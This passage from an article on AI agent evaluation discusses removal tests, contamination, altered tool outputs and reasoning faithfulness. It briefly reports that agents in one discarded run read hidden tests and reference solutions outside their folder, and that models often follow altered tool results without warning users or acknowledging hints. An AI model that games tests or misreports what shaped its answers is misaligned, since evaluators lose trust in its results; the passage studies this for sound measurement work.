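A string of eight lowercase letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values (36⁸), so 180 random guesses would have about a 1 in 16 billion chance of including the correct one. With four characters, the chance would be about 1 in 9,300.

Singh ran each task three times per condition, for 180 runs in each. Agents without memory passed 21 runs (11.7%), compared with 89 (49.4%) for agents with a word-for-word record of the earlier events. Agents guessing random strings would have passed far fewer than 21.

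Most of these successes came from six tasks in which the agent had to avoid being misled by earlier information. In four of them, it had to ignore a false lesson, such as a wrong explanation for a failed test. In the other two, nothing from the earlier sessions was relevant. An agent with no memory can't be misled this way, and it passed all 18 runs, while the agent with the word-for-word record failed all 18. Singh's rules for new tasks required an agent without memory to fail, so it is unclear how these six were accepted.

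On the other 54 tasks, agents without memory passed only 3 of 162 runs (1.9%), compared with 89 (54.9%) for agents with the word-for-word record. Leaving out the six tasks therefore lowers the retained share from 24% to 3%. Some of the older tasks also don't depend on a random string, which might explain the last three successes. One requires a to-do list program to keep numbering new items upwards even after the user deletes finished ones, and many programmers would do this anyway.

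Singh generated the strings once, when creating the tasks, and kept them fixed. The published task files include some of them, so future models could learn them in training. A stronger design would generate new answers for every run. In the refund example, the software could set the e-reader's price to a random amount from $0.01 to $1,000.00 before each run and store it in the database. A blind guess at the refund would then be right at most once in 50,000 attempts, and an old answer key would not help.

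An agent can still find the answer file when the answers are random. Singh discarded an early set of results after discovering that agents could read files outside their project folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. In later runs, the agents' file system didn't contain those files.

### What invented answers cost

Tests with random answers are easier to interpret, but they may be less like real work. Many DreamBench-SWE tasks reward exact copying. Agents using the commercial memory service Mem0 with its default settings passed 21 of 180 runs, the same number as agents without memory. In the failures that Singh examined, the service had found the relevant memory but changed some characters in the string. A file marker has to match exactly, but a programmer can use a colleague's reason for rejecting a design without remembering the exact words.

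Singh also acknowledges that small, specially prepared projects may not represent commercial software, which has more interconnected parts and less clear requests. ToolQA's diaries have a similar weakness because their entries are random combinations. Nobody in them has a weekly meeting or a project that develops over several months, so the questions can't test how well an agent handles such patterns.

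ReplicationBench uses real papers and data, but it includes only numerical results that an ordinary workstation can reproduce within hours, and the agent never has to decide what to investigate. The answers are also public, so an agent that could search the web might find the original paper.

As a compromise, a tester could keep the real task but change the data. They could remove a random tenth of the stars from the Gaia table and rerun the original analysis. The correct count would fall to about 778,000, and no published paper would contain the new figure. An agent that still answered 864,268 would almost certainly be repeating the published result.

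## How to tell the causes apart

The table below compares the six removal tests and gives one main result from each. The scores aren't comparable across rows because the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, naming the file that contains a bug is far easier than fixing the bug.

| Setting | What the tester removed | What the prompt revealed | Grading | Remaining success | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
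| Function calling | Functions that three successful models had all used | A tool might be missing | Any reply without a stop signal counted as continuing | Unknown; agents carried on with 23.5–73.9% of tasks | None established; contamination suggested |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | All tools | The model should give its best guess | Stored answer; one right attempt in four was enough | 20.4–44.5% | Knowledge inside the model established; leaked answers suggested |
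| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | The repository | The model had only the issue text and the repository's name | Exact match with a file in the original patch | 60–76% | Contamination established for some fixes; its effect on scores only suggested |
| Images (three benchmarks) | The images | Nothing | Stored multiple-choice answer | 32–50%, against 20–25% for guessing | Dataset patterns established for one specially trained model; cues and leaks suggested for others |
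| Mathematics (MATH-500) | The last 40% of each question | Nothing | Right final answer | 53.6% for one Qwen model | Contamination established |
| Astrophysics research | The ability to run code | The model had to guess | Number within the paper's tolerance | 1.8–8.3% | None established; memory suggested |

A correct answer without the tool did not reveal its cause in any of these cases. The clearest evidence of contamination, in mathematics and coding, came from models reproducing benchmark text that was not in their prompts. Telling the causes apart takes several further checks, and their order matters because an overlooked substitute tool or a lenient grader can look just like memorisation in the later tests.

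### Rule out a flawed test, then luck

The tester should first make sure that nothing left in place can do the removed tool's job. People who know the tools can read a sample of requests alongside the list of remaining tools and judge whether they could still complete each task. Cheng and colleagues checked a sample this way, and their results imply that 33 to 89 of their 1,036 function-calling tasks were still solvable (95% confidence interval).

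They also warn that their method only suits a fixed set of tools. An agent that can look for new tools or run its own code may find a substitute for the missing one. For example, if the tester removes the search engine but leaves code execution, the agent might still fetch web pages with Python. Checking for substitute tools rules out legitimate success with one of them, but not answers the model produces without any tool.

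Next, the tester should run the benchmark's original grader on every answer and record whether the agent declined, answered wrongly or answered correctly. Counting the runs in which the agent continued is not a substitute. The tester should also read a sample of the passing answers to check whether the grader accepts wrong ones. The answers that remain after these checks are correct, but the reason the agent got them right is still unknown.

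The runs with and without the tool need the same scoring rule. In *LiveBrowseComp*, tools raised MiniMax M2.5's BrowseComp score by 28.5 points when both scores counted the best of four attempts. Comparing its best-of-four score without tools to its average single-attempt score with tools would understate the gain as 15.9 points.

The chance floor comes next. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, and each guess succeeds with probability c. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, which gives:

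k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A model that scores 44% on five-option questions without the image would be answering (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 30% of them correctly without guessing.

This correction accounts for luck across the whole set, but it doesn't identify which right answers were lucky. To find those, the tester needs to run each item several times, with the options in a new order each time. The correction also doesn't separate knowledge from cues in the wording. If those cues let a model eliminate two of the five options, its guesses will be right 33% of the time instead of 20%, and the formula will count the difference as knowledge.

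### Compare old items with matched fresh ones

Fresh items show whether success without the tool carries over to questions the model can't have seen. They need to match the old items in format, subject and difficulty for people. If closed-book accuracy stays high on the fresh items, memorised answers can't be the main explanation, and cues or general knowledge become more likely. A sharp fall is harder to interpret, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

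A search agent answers 400 old items and 400 matched fresh ones. The answers are names, so blind guesses almost never succeed. On the old items, its accuracy is 80% with the search tool and 30% without. On the fresh items, it is 62% with the tool and 8% without. The tool therefore adds 50 points on the old items and 54 on the fresh ones. By this measure, tool use is no worse on the fresh items, even though accuracy with the tool is 18 points lower.

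The table divides the items by whether the agent was right in each condition, on the assumption that the agent still correctly answers every item it can answer closed-book when it has the tool.

| With the tool | Without the tool | Old items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 200 (50%) | 216 (54%) |
| Right | Right | 120 (30%) | 32 (8%) |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80 (20%) | 152 (38%) |

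The agent answered half of the old items correctly only with the search tool, and failed on another 20% with or without it. It could answer the remaining 30% without searching, so it is unclear whether it relied on the search results when it had them.

The assumption behind the table often fails because tools can turn right answers into wrong ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways this happens. A search can return a wrong value, which the model uses instead of the right one from memory. A search can also return nothing useful, and the model gives up an answer it would otherwise have got right.

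*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) gives an idea of how common such losses are. The researchers asked seven models the same questions twice, once telling them to use only memory and once telling them to use only tools. The two answers disagreed on 14.1% to 83.2% of the questions, depending on the model. GPT-4o was right from memory but wrong with tools on 2.7% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-72B the figure was 11.6%, more than the 8.3% it got right only with tools. Some of these disagreements are probably chance, since a model can answer the same question differently even under the same conditions.

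Suppose the agent answered 120 old items correctly closed-book but got 40 of them wrong when it searched. For the totals to stay the same, it must have got 240 items right only with the tool, 80 right both ways and 40 wrong both ways. The tool gain would still be 50 points, because it reflects only the difference between the number of items right only with the tool and the number right only without it. The tester therefore needs to record results for each item rather than just compare two averages.

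The item counts also give the confidence interval. If u items are right only with the tool, v are right only without it, and n is the total, then:

tool gain = (u − v) / n

standard error = √(u + v − (u − v)² / n) / n

For the old items in the table, the standard error is √(200 − 100) / 400 = 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the 50-point gain is about 45 to 55. If 40 items had gone wrong with the tool, the interval would widen to about 43 to 57.

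The two tool gains differ by 4 points (interval −3 to 11), which could easily be due to chance. The 18-point fall in the headline score (interval 12 to 24) is clearly real.

The tool gain held up partly because the fresh set gave the tool more items to help with. Among items the agent couldn't answer on its own, it got 200 of 280 old ones right with the tool (71%), but only 216 of 368 fresh ones (59%). The tool gain alone doesn't show this drop. The agent may search less well when it has no half-remembered name to look for, or the search engine may cover recent pages poorly.

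Closed-book accuracy was 22 points lower on the fresh items than on the old ones, with an interval of 17 to 27. Contamination may not be the only cause, because general knowledge also helps with older facts but not with facts newer than the training data. The fresh items may also contain fewer cues if their writers were more careful, and matching for difficulty is never exact.

To help separate these effects, the tester could write a third set of items, made up of new, unpublished questions about facts as old and well known as those in the original benchmark. If the agent answered 24% of these without the tool, the 16-point gap between this set and the fresh items would mostly reflect knowledge of older facts. Only the 6-point gap between the original items and this set could come from having seen the benchmark, and cues particular to the original items could also explain part of that gap.

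### Change what the tool returns

Testing on fresh items doesn't explain the 120 undetermined old items. To see what the agent relies on when it has the tool, the tester can change the tool's output so that the correct answer changes too. In the refund example from the first section, the e-reader cost $120 and the correct refund was $102. If the tester changes the price in the database to $140, the correct refund becomes $119. An agent that answers $119 used the tool's output, while one that still answers $102 probably repeated an old answer. The tester should count refusals and other figures separately.

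The test is most informative on items that the model can answer without the tool. *FIDES* (2026), which studies conflicts between retrieved text and memory, excludes questions that a model can't answer without the text, because the model has no remembered answer for the altered text to contradict.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools for 14 models to test whether agents accept false results. They therefore counted following the tool as a failure. Someone who removes a tool to test whether answers depend on it can use the same numbers as evidence.

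For web search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. A search for the current German chancellor might return the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. For code execution, they used 300 arithmetic problems, multiplied or divided each correct result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the cases. The third tool was another language model that summarised documents, and they changed one of the main claims in each summary.

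The table gives averages over the 14 models. The last column covers only items that a model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Answers that used the altered result (%) | Same, on items the model knew (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Document summaries | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

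With web search, the models gave the altered answer more than half the time even when they had known the right one. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on some of the questions with four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which abandoned 33–40% of the answers they had known.

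A correct closed-book answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent ignores its tool. If the 56.4% rate applied to the 120 undetermined items in the invented example, the agent would follow the search results on about 68 of them. Those items still don't measure search ability, but attributing all 120 to memory would underestimate how much the agent uses its tool.

The rate also varies a lot between models, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. With code execution, four OpenAI models gave the altered result on 49–60% of the problems they could solve alone, while Meta's Muse Glimmer did so on 4.7%.

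If an agent sticks to the old answer, the cause depends on the kind of fact. The price in a shop's private database is not general knowledge, so an agent that repeats the old refund has almost certainly seen the item or a copy of the record. An agent that still answers "Laika" may know the history of spaceflight. The test therefore works best with private or invented data.

### Make the change plausible and complete

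An agent can also keep its old answer because the new one is absurd. When Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer with an unrelated one, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models used the replacement only 12.6% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely more on memory when a passage is less plausible.

The quality of the altered text may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed so widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, which only swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time.

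Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, ran into the same difficulty with older models. They rewrote the key evidence in several reading benchmarks so that the right answer changed, and DeepSeek-V3's score on one of them, HotpotQA, fell by about 30%. They chose the rewrites that most strongly contradicted models' existing knowledge, and one illustration replaces Dubai with Mars. Randomly chosen replacements lowered scores less. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that their rewrites are better at defeating memorisation, but models may also be less likely to follow stranger evidence.

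In another test, they kept the passages the same and changed each question so that the original answer became wrong. Models still gave the original answer to 13–40% of the changed HotpotQA questions. This test has the advantage of counting original answers directly, but the passages still contained them, so a model that misread the question could have copied the answer from the passage instead of recalling it.

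The tester also has to change every copy of the answer that the agent can find. If some documents keep the old value, the result will mainly show which document the agent trusts. *DRNOISE* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its 100 research tasks concern records that the researchers wrote themselves, so memory should play little part. In one task, the agent has to combine several records to identify Brindle Components as the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time.

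The researchers then added one false document that directly named another supplier, and left all the true records in place. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two other strong models lost 66 and 81 percentage points. Someone who ran a removal test by changing only one document could get a similar result and wrongly conclude that the agent never uses its memory.

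Contradictory documents also make grading harder. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents two passages with conflicting answers. Accuracy was 3.0–6.5%, compared with 39.0–65.0% when the passages agreed. We can't tell from the low scores which source the agents preferred. For example, an agent that sensibly reports both answers can fail a grader that requires an exact match.

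The change should go into the tool's actual output rather than the prompt. In a comparison of six models, Yang and colleagues found that agents used altered calculations 40.2% of the time when they came from the code tool, but 1.8% when the user supplied them. The two conditions also differed in which tools the agents could use, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap. For web search, the difference was small (75.4% and 77.4%).

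When nobody can say what the right answer would be after the change, the tester can swap in the wrong input and check whether performance drops. *APeB* (2026) did this with a test in which models use a shopper's history to predict which product that person bought. Across 500 shopping sessions, the shopper's real history helped substantially, while another shopper's history of the same length was hardly more useful than none. If the models had mainly memorised which product goes with which search query, the real history would have made little difference. Such a swap can show that the input matters on average, but it can't identify the individual items that a model answered from memory.

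### What logs and written reasoning can reveal

The transcripts from these tests may contain further clues about where an answer came from. Tool-call logs are most useful for ruling out a source. If no tool result contained the answer, or anything the agent could have worked it out from, the answer came from somewhere else. It is much harder to show that the agent used a result it received.

*DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) divides the accuracy of search agents into two parts, the chance of retrieving the answer and the chance of using it once retrieved. It notes that models often fail with the answer in front of them, sometimes because they trust their own knowledge too much. But multiplying the two parts leaves out agents that are right without having retrieved the answer. The full expression is:

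P(right) = P(found) × P(right | found) + P(not found) × P(right | not found)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the answer appears in the search results for 300 of the 400 old items, and the agent gets 260 of these right. It also gets 60 of the other 100 right. The first term is then 65%, while the agent's accuracy is 80%. The 15-point difference comes from the 60 correct answers that didn't appear in the search results. The agent may have worked some of these out from several pages, so a person would need to read those transcripts. The model may also have already known some of the 260 answers that did appear.

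Written reasoning can add evidence that the log lacks. When two Qwen models in the study by Yang and colleagues followed the altered code output, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of runs and included the correct value in 64–73%. In the latter runs, the model evidently had the correct value, although its final answer gave no sign of it. Across web search and code execution, only 4.2% of the final answers that used an altered result warned the user about it.

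Only 4.1% of such code runs with GPT-5.4-mini included a mention of a conflict. The model may have detected fewer conflicts, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and these may omit conflicts that the model did detect.

To measure how often models acknowledge what influenced them, researchers need to know the influence in advance. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints, such as a suggested answer from the user, to 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Across 12 open-weight models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a tester who reads only the final answers will miss most of them.

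Models may be worse at reporting that they used a memorised answer than that they used a hint, because only the hint is visible in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that remembers the answer doesn't need the reasoning. The paper also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A tidy derivation is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to reach the answer.

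People can also disagree about what a transcript shows. Sun and colleagues had three annotators judge whether the agent had recognised a conflict in each of 50 excerpts, and the annotators agreed 76% of the time.

An explicit admission of recall is more informative than no explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, named the Django version in which an unstated parameter had appeared, which is a good clue that it was drawing on memory. But a model can also write that it remembers something when it is guessing. It is more reliable to interrupt the agent before its first tool call and ask for its answer. If the answer is already right, the tool can't have supplied it. The interruption may prompt a guess that the agent would not otherwise have given, so the tester should repeat the test several times per item.

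### Use recall probes last

By this stage, the tester may have a short list of items that the model answers correctly without the tool more often than chance, and for which it repeats the old answer after the tool's output changes. Recall probes can show whether the model has seen the text of these items. These probes come last because recall alone is weak evidence of how much memory raised the score.

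A good probe asks for something that nobody could work out from the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes one that asks a model to supply, word for word, a wrong option from a multiple-choice question. A capable model can find the right option by solving the problem, but many wrong options would be equally suitable, so it could not work out which one the question used. The researchers used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of up to five words, because an exact match on a long sentence would be too demanding.

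Even so, models sometimes supplied the exact wrong option for newly written questions. The researchers suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, for example, 40 is an easy guess for the fourth. The tester should therefore run the same probe on new questions and compare the two rates. If a model reproduces 25% of the old options and 5% of the new ones, the 5% is a reasonable estimate of how often it succeeds by guessing.

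A match well above that rate is strong evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark, but, as with the shortened mathematics problems, a failed probe doesn't rule this out.

The tester can then compare the results of the probe and the changed-output test for each item. If the model recites the refund question and still answers $102 after the price changes, it has very probably memorised the answer. If it recites the question but answers $119, the question has leaked, but the agent still used the database.
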